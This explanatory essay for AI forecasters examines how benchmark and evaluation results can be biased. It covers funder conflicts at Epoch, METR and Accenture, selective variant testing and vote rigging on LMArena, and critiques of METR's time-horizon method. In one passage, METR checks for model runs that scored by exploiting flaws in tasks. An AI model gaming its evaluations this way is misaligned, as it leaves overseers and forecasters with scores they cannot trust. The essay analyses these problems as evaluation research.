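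The dispute established that Epoch had withheld a conflict of interest from contributors and readers, and that OpenAI had privileged access to the test. It produced no evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems or that Epoch altered a score. The non-disclosure still matters to forecasters, because from November 8 to December 20 even a careful reader couldn't have known to discount FrontierMath for OpenAI's involvement. Forecasters now have to wonder whether other evaluators have signed similar contracts.

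OpenAI had already commissioned harder problems by the time of the clarification. Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to announce such agreements publicly without waiting to be asked. Epoch was also building a separate computer-use benchmark. A staff member guessed that it would stay private but wouldn't commit Epoch to that.

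Since then, Epoch has listed the client, year and purpose of its FrontierMath work for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but not who owns the resulting data. It has also found other funders for the benchmark. Coefficient Giving gave $70,000 for improvements in March 2025, and Schmidt Sciences paid for the pilot of FrontierMath: Open Problems in December 2025. Mathematicians haven't solved the problems in that newer collection, so Epoch has no solutions to give a sponsor. OpenAI has paid for work on the software that checks proposed answers, which leaves less scope for an unfair advantage, provided that other labs can use the same checker.

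### A lab that pays its own evaluator

In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (September 18, 2026), Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would supply embedded evaluators, who work inside a lab with access close to an employee's. They will try to provoke harmful behaviour from Anthropic's models, assess the models' alignment and test their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. That averages $200 million a year per company, about four times the total donations Epoch lists since 2022.

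Anthropic will pay for the evaluation directly. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that Anthropic said in the same announcement that the money should come from pooled or government sources, which don't yet exist. Accenture also has more users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, than any other Anthropic customer. In December 2025, Anthropic had already announced a joint business group with Accenture and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude.

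A month after the Accenture deal, Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that an evaluator should have the necessary expertise, hold no equity in the company, and not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture, whose yearly revenue is around $70 billion, probably meets the financial condition if "depend" means that it would struggle without Anthropic's money. But it sells consulting built around Claude, and a report that Claude was unsafe would hurt that business. An accounting firm that sold its audit client's products would face questions about its independence even if those sales were a small share of its income.

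Anthropic's other evaluators include METR, which takes no fee, and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit. The arrangement with METR avoids the problem of payment but is harder to expand. Gyges puts METR's staff at about 35, of whom only some evaluate models, while Anthropic employs thousands. Labs have the money to pay for evaluation on a larger scale, and until governments or a common fund pay for it instead, there may be much less evaluation without the labs' money.

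### People who move between the organisations

Besiroglu left Epoch in April 2025, three months after his apology, to found Mechanize with the Epoch researchers Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett. The start-up builds simulated workplaces where labs can train and test AI agents, and its stated aim is to automate all work. Its backers included Nat Friedman, who had paid for the FrontierMath pilot. Some of Epoch's supporters were dismayed that people donors had paid to inform the public about AI were now helping to accelerate its development.

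The founders planned to sell to AI labs, but their public forecasts don't suggest that they had been exaggerating AI progress. In the month of the launch, Erdil and Besiroglu argued on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that artificial general intelligence was still about 30 years away, much later than most people in the field were predicting. A start-up doesn't need short timelines to make money from labs, and it's hard to tell from a researcher's future employer which way their earlier work might be biased.

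People also move from labs to evaluators. Beth Barnes worked at OpenAI before she founded METR, and the economist Tom Cunningham joined METR from OpenAI in 2025. Kokotajlo, the forecaster, is also a former OpenAI employee. These people know how labs work, which an evaluator badly needs, and some former employees are among the labs' harshest critics. The risks are that they keep shares in a former employer or hope to return to it, and disclosure rules mainly help with the shares.

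Gyges objects most strongly to METR's social ties. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works in Constellation, a research centre that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would force many people with such ties to withdraw. Some of METR's donors also have links to AI companies. The main funders of Coefficient Giving have invested in Anthropic, and its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a RAND programme that Coefficient had supported. Gyges suspects that Coefficient intended the money for METR all along, but admits to having no proof.

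These links could bias METR, but they don't show that it has ever softened a finding, and Gyges doesn't identify a METR result that was wrong. The links matter most when METR has to make a judgement, such as whether a lab's safety argument is convincing, and less for the time horizon, whose calculations outsiders can check.

### What happened when Gujarat changed who paid

Goldman's cancer-drug figures couldn't show whether sponsors change the conclusions, but an experiment can test this by assigning the payment arrangement at random. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports such an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. A scheme ordered by a court in 1996 required the most polluting plants there to hire private auditors, who measured their emissions and reported to the state regulator. Each plant chose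 and paid its own auditor.

The researchers worked with the regulator and 473 plants. For two years, 240 plants kept the old system, while a random 233 had a new one with four changes:

- the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random
- a central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee
- independent engineers repeated a random sample of the measurements
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

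Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, when 59% actually did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Auditors who worked under both systems at once also reported more truthfully under the new one, so replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones doesn't explain the improvement. Plants in the new system also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations compared with the others.

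Under the old system, passing an audit for particulates was weak evidence that a plant met the limit. If 59 plants in every 100 broke the limit and auditors reported only 7, they passed at least 52 of the 59, or 88%. Even if they passed every plant that met the limit, the likelihood ratio of a pass was at most 1/0.88, or about 1.13. That is close to the ratio the doubter gave the evaluator in the earlier example. If the new system cut false passes for particulates by the same 80%, auditors would have passed about 18% of violators, and the ratio could have been as high as 5.7.

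It is hard to tell how much of this improvement came from central payment, because the researchers made the other changes to the same plants. Anthropic's preference for pooled funding corresponds only to central payment, one of the four changes. A lab that contributed to a common fund but still chose its evaluator could favour lenient ones, which would give evaluators that wanted to be chosen again an incentive to be lenient. Repeated measurements may have mattered at least as much as the source of the money, since an auditor who expects their readings to be checked has a reason to be accurate whoever pays.

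AI evaluators also differ from the Gujarat auditors in important ways. The auditors reported to a regulator and had little public reputation to lose, whereas METR and Epoch would lose much of their influence if forecasters caught them slanting a result. Neither METR nor Epoch depends mainly on the labs it measures. And once a lab has released a model, a rival evaluator can test it again, which provides something like Gujarat's repeated measurements without anyone organising them.

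The plant owners also wanted every audit to show a reading below the limit, whereas labs usually want their models to look capable in a benchmark and harmless in a safety assessment. Pressure from a paying lab could therefore raise a capability score, which would make timelines look shorter, and lower an estimate of danger.

Of the arrangements here, Anthropic's with Accenture most resembles the old system in Gujarat, since the company being assessed chose the assessor and pays it. Accenture has more reputation at stake than a local pollution auditor, and Anthropic has at least stated the problem openly. But much of what an embedded evaluator sees will be internal to the lab, so no rival can repeat the assessment. An equivalent of Gujarat's engineers would be a second team with the same access, chosen and paid by someone other than Anthropic.

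## Can labs choose which of their results a leaderboard shows?

A lab can privately test several models on LMArena's voters and release the one the voters like best. It can't choose who votes, whereas the polluting plants in Gujarat could influence an audit by choosing the auditor. In April 2025, this selective release led to a public dispute over whether the site's rankings could be trusted.

### How votes become a rating

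LMArena calls each comparison of two anonymous answers a battle, and the visitor can vote for one answer or declare a tie. Ranking models by the share of battles they win would be unfair, because some face stronger opponents than others. LMArena therefore uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that also ranks athletes and video-game players. It gives each model a rating and assumes that, leaving ties aside,

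probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating)/400)).

The site's software finds the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. Only the differences between ratings are meaningful. With a 20-point lead, the formula gives 1/(1 + 10^(−0.05)), so voters should prefer the leader about 53% of the time. A 100-point lead corresponds to winning 64% of votes, and a 400-point lead to 91%.

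Ratings are noisy because they come from a limited number of votes. For a model that faces opponents of similar strength, the standard error is about 347 divided by the square root of the number of votes, or 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6.3 after 3,000. LMArena's official ranks allow for this by placing a model below only those that are clearly better. But a lab can still quote the rating by itself in an announcement.

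### What a lab gains by testing many variants

Suppose a lab privately tests *n* equally good variants of a model, and the noise in each rating has a standard deviation of σ. If the lab shows only the highest score, that score will usually be too high, because it belongs to the luckiest variant. The table gives the expected gain in rating points.

| Variants tested | Expected gain | With 1,000 votes each | With 3,000 votes each |
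|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56σ | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 1.5σ | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 2.0σ | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 2.2σ | 25 | 14 |

A 13-point gain corresponds to fewer than 2 extra votes in 100 and would often count as a tie in the official ranks, but it can easily change the order of scores. A rival that submits one equally good model, with the same number of votes, has only a 1 in 28 chance of beating the highest score among 27 such models.

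New votes on the released model gradually remove this kind of gain. If the winning variant keeps its original 3,000 votes, another 3,000 will cut the expected gain from 13 points to about 6. If the site counts only the new votes, the gain disappears. Either way, the correction comes after the launch, when many people have already read about the score. It doesn't come at all if the site stops showing the model to voters, or if the lab releases a different model from the one it tested.

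New votes also won't remove a gain that comes from real differences between the variants. Suppose their true ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points. The best-scoring of 27 variants, with 3,000 votes each, should then score about 42 points above the average. About 4 of those points would be luck, but the other 38 would last because voters really would prefer that variant.

Those 38 points are a distortion if LMArena's voters like the variant only because it is more flattering or better formatted. In that case, its score will exaggerate its ability at other work. If voters like it because it reasons better, the lab has used the leaderboard to find its best model.

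### *The Leaderboard Illusion* and LMArena's reply

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed criticism. It combined several datasets covering about 2 million battles, 243 models and 42 providers. Eight of the thirteen authors worked at Cohere, whose models LMArena ranks. They began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models seemed to appear less often than its competitors. The paper discloses this, and the other authors came from universities and the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI. Still, Cohere had something to gain from discrediting the leaderboard or changing its rules.

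LMArena removes private tests from the data it releases, so the researchers ran a program that asked the site's anonymous models who had made them. It recorded 5,864 battles from January to March 2025. The researchers identified 27 private variants from Meta, 10 from Google and 7 from Amazon. Meta had another 16 on the separate leaderboard for models that handle images. These counts are approximate, because models sometimes misstate who made them and the researchers couldn't attribute 14 of the models. The version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* presented at the NeurIPS conference no longer names Meta in its abstract, but still says that one provider tested 27 variants before releasing a model that ranked second.

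In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena didn't dispute the count of 27, but it denied that the practice was secret or reserved for favoured labs. It said that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any provider could submit as many variants as the site had room for. It also said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI.

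That weakens the charge of favouritism, although Cohere ran its private tests for the study and had learned of the practice only by talking to LMArena. LMArena also promised to state explicitly that every provider may test multiple variants, which suggests that the old policy wasn't clear. The two sides agreed on the main point. LMArena confirmed that it publishes results only for publicly available models, so labs could choose which of their results the public saw.

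The two sides disagreed most about the size of the gain, which the original paper put at about 100 points. LMArena objected in *Feedback on Figure 7* that the researchers had drawn the variants' ratings from a bell curve and that the width they chose determined the answer. LMArena ran its own simulation with identical variants and found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. A revised version of the paper gives about 50 points for 20 variants, though one of its summary boxes still lists 100 points for 10.

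LMArena's figure of 11 points covers only luck, and it is close to the 14 points in the table above. Singh and colleagues' figure of 50 also includes real differences between variants, which they had to assume. LMArena was right that luck adds little and that its effect fades. It also argued that a benchmark is meant for choosing truly better variants, which is reasonable only if voters' preferences are a good guide to quality. Nobody outside Meta and LMArena has the scores of the 27 variants, so outsiders can't calculate how much Meta gained.

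The researchers also tried the method on LMArena. They submitted two identical copies of a small Cohere model without telling LMArena they were identical, and the copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models in between. LMArena replied that the confidence intervals overlapped and that the difference was ordinary noise. That is correct, but a lab that can keep the higher score still benefits from the noise. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

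Labs that run their own models on LMArena can collect every prompt that users send to those models. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the site's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, had together received 29.7%. LMArena objected that the paper undercounted open models, which made up 40.9% by its own statistics. But the paper counts fully open-source models separately, at 8.9%, and adding the two groups gives 38.6%, which is close to LMArena's figure.

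Part of the imbalance came from LMArena's decisions about which models to show. One OpenAI model and one Google model each appeared in 34% of the sampled battles on their busiest days, while the highest figure for any Allen Institute model was about 3%. LMArena said that, under its policy, it shows the best models more often to give users a better experience. This is sensible for a popular website, but it also gives the leading labs more data on what voters ask.

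To test whether data from LMArena helps a model, the researchers trained three copies of a Cohere model that differed only in how much of their training data came from the site. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from LMArena, with an OpenAI model as the judge. The table shows how often each copy beat a Llama model and how it scored on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

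| Share of training data from LMArena | Wins on ArenaHard | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose 112% in relative terms, while general knowledge didn't improve. LMArena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed test with no human voters, so the experiment doesn't show a 112% gain on the real leaderboard. The objection is correct, and the NeurIPS abstract claims the gain only on ArenaHard. But ArenaHard results correlate closely with LMArena's rankings, so the experiment is still good evidence that a lab can improve its answers to LMArena-style prompts without making its model more knowledgeable. Prompts also recur, and about 7% of those that Cohere received in December 2024 came back word for word in January.

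LMArena's code listed 47 models as retired, but Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles, including 80% of proprietary models and slightly less than 90% of open ones. LMArena promised to mark retired models clearly.

The removals could also make the ratings less accurate. The Bradley–Terry method can rank two models that were never compared directly if they had common opponents, but it assumes that the mix of tasks stays the same. On LMArena, the share of non-English prompts rose from 24% in April 2023 to 44% in January 2025. The researchers simulated ratings for four models while the mix of tasks changed, and found that retiring one halfway through changed the ranking of the other three. They chose the win rates themselves, so the simulation shows that this can happen but not how often it has.

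### The Llama 4 launch

The clearest case of a misleading result came a few weeks before the paper. When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena for "an experimental chat version", which ranked second. The downloadable model was different, and testers soon noticed that it performed worse elsewhere than the ranking suggested.

LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles. Its answers were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The experimental version fell from second to fifth when LMArena turned on style control, which adjusts ratings for features such as length and formatting. LMArena then tested the downloadable model, which ranked 32nd on April 12. That rank may make the model look worse than it was, since many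 scores were nearly equal and some older models ranked above widely used ones from Anthropic. At its release, the downloadable model ranked 15th of 101 on the ECI, according to Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick*.

LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to suit human preferences. But heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that LMArena's rules didn't specifically forbid customised versions, and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name. Meta denied training on test sets and blamed the uneven quality on services that were still setting the model up. LeCun later admitted that the team used different models for different benchmarks, which fits what happened on LMArena but doesn't prove that anyone trained on test questions.

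More votes would not have fixed this error, because they would have measured the experimental version more precisely while the public used a different one.

### What the site has changed since

LMArena, which became Arena in January 2026, no longer lets labs do as Meta did and get a score with one model but release another. Its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, requires a lab that wants a score before its model's full release to confirm in writing that it will release the identical model. If the lab releases a different one, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until Arena can retest it.

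LMArena has also made lucky scores easier to recognise. It first proposed a warning label only for models whose lab had tested more than ten variants in parallel. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, it adopted a stricter rule in September 2025, under which any model that a lab tested anonymously before release has a "preliminary" score until enough new votes arrive. The policy doesn't say how many votes are enough, though the original proposal set the number at 2,000.

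Labs can still choose among unreleased variants. Once Arena starts testing a public model, the lab can't stop the test, and Arena will publish the score. But a lab can withdraw an unreleased model at any time, and only the lab receives the results. The table compares the current policy with Singh and colleagues' five recommendations.

| Recommendation | Arena's current policy |
|---|---|
| Publish the score of every variant | Only the lab sees scores for unreleased models |
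| Set a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time | No fixed limit, but the site's capacity restricts testing |
| Retire equal shares of proprietary and open models | No quota; Arena may retire models that are inaccessible, outdated or worse value |
| Choose the battles that reduce uncertainty fastest | Public models usually have equal chances, with adjustments for user experience |
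| List every retired model | Arena keeps a public list |

In July 2025, LMArena began to give less weight to battles involving models that appear often. It says this keeps the ratings unbiased however often it shows each model. The change should help with unequal sampling, but it can't correct for a lab choosing to publish only its best variant. LMArena still gives labs conversation data from their private tests to help them improve their models, so a lab that tests more variants can collect more data.

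### Rigged votes and voters' tastes

Outsiders can also try to change a ranking by voting dishonestly. One way is to identify which anonymous answer came from a favoured model and always vote for it. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) found this inefficient, because any one model appeared in only about 1% of battles. But a vote between two other models can also improve the favoured model's rank by lowering a close competitor's rating. Using about 1.7 million past votes, the study found that a few hundred rigged votes of this kind could move a model up the ranking.

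Leaderboard rankings can be nearly as fragile without selective reporting as with it. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) found that removing very few votes can reorder the top models. Forecasters should give little weight to which of two nearly tied models ranks first.

In 2025 LMArena strengthened its filters for repeated prompts and for prompts that ask a model to identify itself, and began removing votes from people with statistically abnormal voting patterns. These changes should make crude rigging harder, though an attacker who votes normally most of the time would be more difficult to catch.

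Voters' habits can bias the ratings even if nobody cheats. In May 2026 Arena began counting votes from a new source, battles that it inserts into ordinary one-to-one chats. It found that these votes favoured the answer on the left, and also favoured models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier replies. It corrected for both biases by adding terms to the Bradley–Terry model, so that those terms, rather than the ratings, absorb the advantage. The same approach can also adjust for length and formatting, but it can't fully separate style from substance, because a longer answer may win either by looking impressive or by containing more useful information.

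A single ranking also hides how models' relative standing varies with the kind of prompt. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) fitted separate Bradley–Terry ratings to categories of prompts in LMArena's data. Across four of the categories, three different models ranked first: two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and one of OpenAI's GPT-4o. A model can therefore rise in the overall ranking because users start asking different questions.

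In July 2026, Arena launched AutoEvals, which its *Product Changelog* describes as ranking models with reward models based on millions of user preferences. A reward model is an AI system that predicts which answer people would prefer. Reward models make testing faster, but they will probably reproduce any preference for style that remains in users' votes.

### How much Arena scores matter for timelines

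Timeline forecasters seem to give Arena scores little direct weight. The AI Futures Project's August 2026 forecast used time horizons, coding uplift and revenue, not Arena ratings. This makes sense, because a model could win 90% of its battles against last year's best model and still be unable to run a research project. Arena has been moving closer to what forecasters need. Its Agent Arena, launched in June 2026, ranks models on signals from longer tasks, such as whether users download the files an agent produces and how often they have to correct it.

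The scores can still influence forecasts indirectly, because labs advertise them and journalists report them. Someone who judged the race between labs by Llama 4's launch would have placed Meta just behind the leader. LMArena corrected that impression within about a week, so the error would barely affect a trend drawn over several years. It would matter much more to a forecaster who revised their estimate on launch day and didn't check again.

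## How is METR's time horizon measured, and what do critics dispute?

METR's time horizon has influenced timeline forecasts far more than any ranking of chatbots. It expresses a model's ability in human working time, so one graph can show both a 2019 model that can do two-second tasks and a 2026 model that can do tasks of many hours. Critics have objected to nearly every step of the method. If correct, most of their objections would shift the whole line on the graph up or down, and only a few would change its slope.

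### From timed tasks to a horizon

METR starts with self-contained tasks that a computer can score. The original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), used 170 such tasks from three collections.

| Collection | Tasks | Human time | Typical task |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | Pick out which of four files is a shell script |
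| HCAST | 97 | 1 minute to 30 hours | Fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation |
| RE-Bench | 7 | 8 hours | Solve a research engineering problem in machine learning |

METR pays people to do these tasks and times them. They work in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity and have about five years' experience on average. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so one very slow attempt distorts it less than it would an ordinary average. The original study recorded more than 800 attempts totalling 2,529 hours. It had no usable human time for 21 tasks, so the researchers estimated how long those would take.

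Each AI model gets the same instructions as the people, along with software that lets it use tools. METR runs the model several times on each task (eight in the original study, six now) and marks each run as a success or a failure. If a task is scored on a scale, the pass mark represents human performance. Staff also look for runs where the model scored well by exploiting a flaw in the task, and re-score them if necessary.

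METR then fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to each model's results. The curve relates success to the logarithm of task length, so going from 10 minutes to 20 counts as the same step as going from 10 hours to 20. If *t* is the task's human time, then

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*).

The software finds the values of *h* and *β* that make the model's results most probable, giving less weight to each task that belongs to a large family of similar ones. The 50% horizon is *h*, because setting *t* equal to *h* gives a probability of one half. The slope *β* determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Rearranging the formula gives the task length at which the model succeeds with probability *p*:

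*t* = *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/*β*).

A hypothetical model with *h* = 120 minutes and *β* = 0.8 has a 50% horizon of 120 minutes, because the bracket equals 1 when *p* = 0.5. When *p* = 0.8 the bracket equals ¼, so the 80% horizon is 120 × (¼)^1.25, or 21 minutes. The same curve predicts 75% success on half-hour tasks and 25% on eight-hour tasks. Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap in real models, whose 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

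The horizon describes the difficulty of the task, though people often take it for the time an AI can work unsupervised. An AI usually finishes much faster than a person would. Its chance of success also varies between tasks at its horizon length, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of about that length, METR found that it always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

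### A steeper line and wider intervals

A later version of METR's March 2025 paper, which adds OpenAI's o3, estimates the doubling time since 2019 at 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. The horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3. Kwa and colleagues were more confident in the slope than in any single model's horizon, because a suite with easy tasks raises every model's estimate.

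METR revised its task suite in January 2026, adding 73 tasks, removing 15 and changing 53 others, for a new total of 228. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. The revision did not change the long-run trend, but it made recent progress look faster.

| Models released | Doubling time, old suite | Doubling time, revised suite |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 197 days |
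| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR didn't re-test the models from before 2023, so both long-run figures use the old estimates for them. The recent trend steepened because the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably cover a slightly different range of difficulty. The new figures fall within the old margins of error, but the revision still shows that a good-faith choice of tasks can change the slope.

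Models soon outgrew the revised suite too. METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Its estimate for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, added in May, was at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

These intervals are wide because few tasks are long enough to show where a strong model starts to fail. Suppose METR estimated the time horizon of the invented model's successor using only five 16-hour tasks, and the successor passed about half of them. The standard error on a success rate from five tasks is 22 percentage points, so the true rate could easily be 28% or 72%. With the same slope of 0.8, those rates correspond to horizons of 5 hours and 53 hours. With 50 such tasks, the range would shrink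 to between 11 and 23 hours.

METR gets its intervals by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing a random sample from its task families, tasks and runs and refitting the curve each time. In some samples a strong model passes nearly all the long tasks, so the fitted curve crosses 50% at a length far beyond any task in the suite. No task in the suite is longer than 30 hours, so the 66-hour upper limit for Opus 4.6 is an extrapolation.

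### What METR measures now

METR responded with a new set of tests, which it described on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The tests include much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. METR said that capabilities relevant to AI R&D were also becoming harder to measure. Its update came two weeks after its heavily redacted assessment of how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic.

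On the longer tasks, progress has remained exponential. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report in The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. That is close to the pace METR had already found for models released since 2023. (Some press reports wrongly give a four-month doubling as the finding of the original graph.)

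METR has also started to test judgement directly. In one exercise, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored them and found none useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These tasks are much more like a research manager's work than fixing a bug is, but the results require more trust in METR. Anyone can refit METR's curve to its published data, whereas judging whether an evaluation is useful depends on the taste of METR's staff.

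### Errors in the human times

An error that changes every task's measured length by the same factor can't change the doubling time. If METR's workers were all twice as slow as they should be, every model's horizon would be twice its true length, but the trend would rise just as fast. The trend changes only if the error varies with task length. Suppose METR timed one-hour tasks correctly but believed that eight-hour tasks took 16 hours. If models' horizons rose from one hour to eight, they would have doubled three times, but the graph would show four doublings.

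*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (Ofir Reich, writing as ErnestScribbler, 2026) tests how much METR's results depend on the human completion times. METR treats each task's length as an exact number, even if it comes from only a few attempts or from a guess. Reich carried the uncertainty through to the final results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons were much less stable. An error as large as the typical difference between one worker and another would multiply or divide them by 2.3. At a doubling time of 131 days, that would shift a forecast by about five months.

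METR also ignores failed attempts when it calculates a task's length, on the grounds that people often failed for irrelevant reasons. But a long failed attempt is still some evidence that a task is long, and when Reich took the failures into account, the horizons rose by 28% to 47%. METR's own analysis of noise suggests that the best models' horizons are too high. About 80% of its researchers' guesses were within a factor of four of the true length. In noisy data the most extreme values are usually exaggerated, so the longest tasks are probably shorter than METR thinks. Correcting for this might lower the best models' horizons by 30%, which would roughly cancel out the increase Reich found, though METR couldn't rule out anything from no change to a 60% drop.

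Errors that could change the trend are harder to dismiss. People had completed only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in the January suite under timed conditions. Thomas Kwa, one of the original study's main authors, argued in a January 2026 note for METR that even errors that grow with task length would barely affect the long-run trend, because the longest tasks are about 10,000 times as long as the shortest. But he also reported his colleague Tom Cunningham's warning that if METR has misjudged the long tasks as a group, it may have misjudged how much progress accelerated in 2025. Reich raises a related possibility that he couldn't test. If METR gave the hardest tasks to its best workers, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short compared with those for easier tasks, and the true trend would be steeper than the graph shows.

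Kwa and colleagues may have encountered this kind of distortion themselves. They repeated their analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems for which other people had estimated how long humans would take, and found a doubling time of around 70 days. They suggested that those estimates might be too low, especially for the easier problems, which would make the trend line too steep.

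Human workers succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues that METR should compare models with people's actual success rates instead of a fixed 50%, since people also fail more often as tasks get longer. This would change both the level and the trend of the time horizon, and by that standard AI would match people on tasks of any length in roughly 2026 or 2027. METR gives little weight to the human success rates because the workers had weak incentives to finish long tasks. This is a serious problem for the proposed comparison, which depends on how often the workers gave up.

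### Software tasks and other kinds of work

METR's tasks mostly involve software, so critics question how much they reveal about anything else. *The “Length” of “Horizons”* argues that software engineering ranges from making a webpage to inventing the transformer, the design behind modern language models, and that learning to do the simple jobs may not bring an AI predictably closer to doing the difficult ones. The essay also argues that METR's tasks don't represent even everyday software work.

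Kwa accepts much of this. When METR applied its method to other fields, horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software, but those for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter. He also mentions OpenAI's SWE-Lancer test, which uses freelance jobs. A job's price should roughly reflect the hours it takes, but it didn't predict whether a model would succeed, and Kwa still doesn't know why.

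METR argues in its defence that horizons have grown exponentially in the other fields too. If that is right, the choice of field affects the level much more than the trend. A field with a horizon 100 times shorter is 6.6 doublings behind, or nearly four years at one doubling every seven months. Witkin, who wrote Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, doesn't accept the other fields as independent confirmation. In a later reply, he objects that annotators guessed many of their task times and that their tasks are just as unrealistic. Several graphs with the same flaw add little evidence beyond the first, as with the experts in Goldman's account who repeat one another.

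Kwa and colleagues also scored their HCAST and RE-Bench tasks for "messiness", using 16 features of real work such as limited resources or a changing environment. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but improved at about the same rate on messy and tidy ones. This is METR's best evidence that unrealistic tasks distort the level of the time horizon but not its growth rate. The evidence is limited because even the messiest tasks in the suite are self-contained and come with a scoring rule.

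### Passing the test and doing the job

A program can pass automatic tests and still be too badly written for a project's maintainers to accept. In follow-up work, METR found that models perform substantially worse when someone assesses the whole result instead of relying on automatic scoring. METR has also tried to measure AI's usefulness more directly by studying developer productivity.

METR also studied maintenance work on its own software, where contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems as the code's regular maintainers. The models performed about as well as the contractors' times would predict, and worse than the maintainers' times would predict. METR therefore describes the horizon as based on how long tasks take a capable newcomer, such as a freelancer or a new hire. An employee who already knows the code could do a "two-hour" task in much less time.

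The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks the discrepancy is far larger. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses data that OpenAI and Google have published on how AI performs in their own staff's work. At 80% success, the horizons that METR's graph would imply for the same models are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Naam also estimates that the best model available on 1 September 2026 should have had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure of about 12 minutes.

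Naam derived the horizons he attributes to the graph from models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, not from METR measurements, so the conversion may account for part of the discrepancy. The 133-fold figure also compares the best model anywhere with one lab's internal results. Even so, a factor of 33 is too large to attribute to rounding or chance, and it fits METR's finding that models do worse when people judge the whole result.

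Kwa gives a reason to think automatic scoring could exaggerate models' ability by a growing factor, which would make the trend wrong as well as the level. Labs train their models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, and they can use any task that a computer can score. To avoid overestimating models, METR would have to make its automatically scored tasks more realistic than the labs' own training tasks, and Kwa says this is hard. As labs train more on such tasks, models could improve faster on METR's suite than in ordinary work. Naam does find that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of the graph predicted, although that is only a few months of data from one company.

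### The shape of the curve

Until March 2026, a mistake in METR's software made every fitted curve slightly too shallow. Correcting it lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. METR then tried other reasonable curves, which lowered those estimates by up to 35% and raised the models' 80% horizons by up to 100%.

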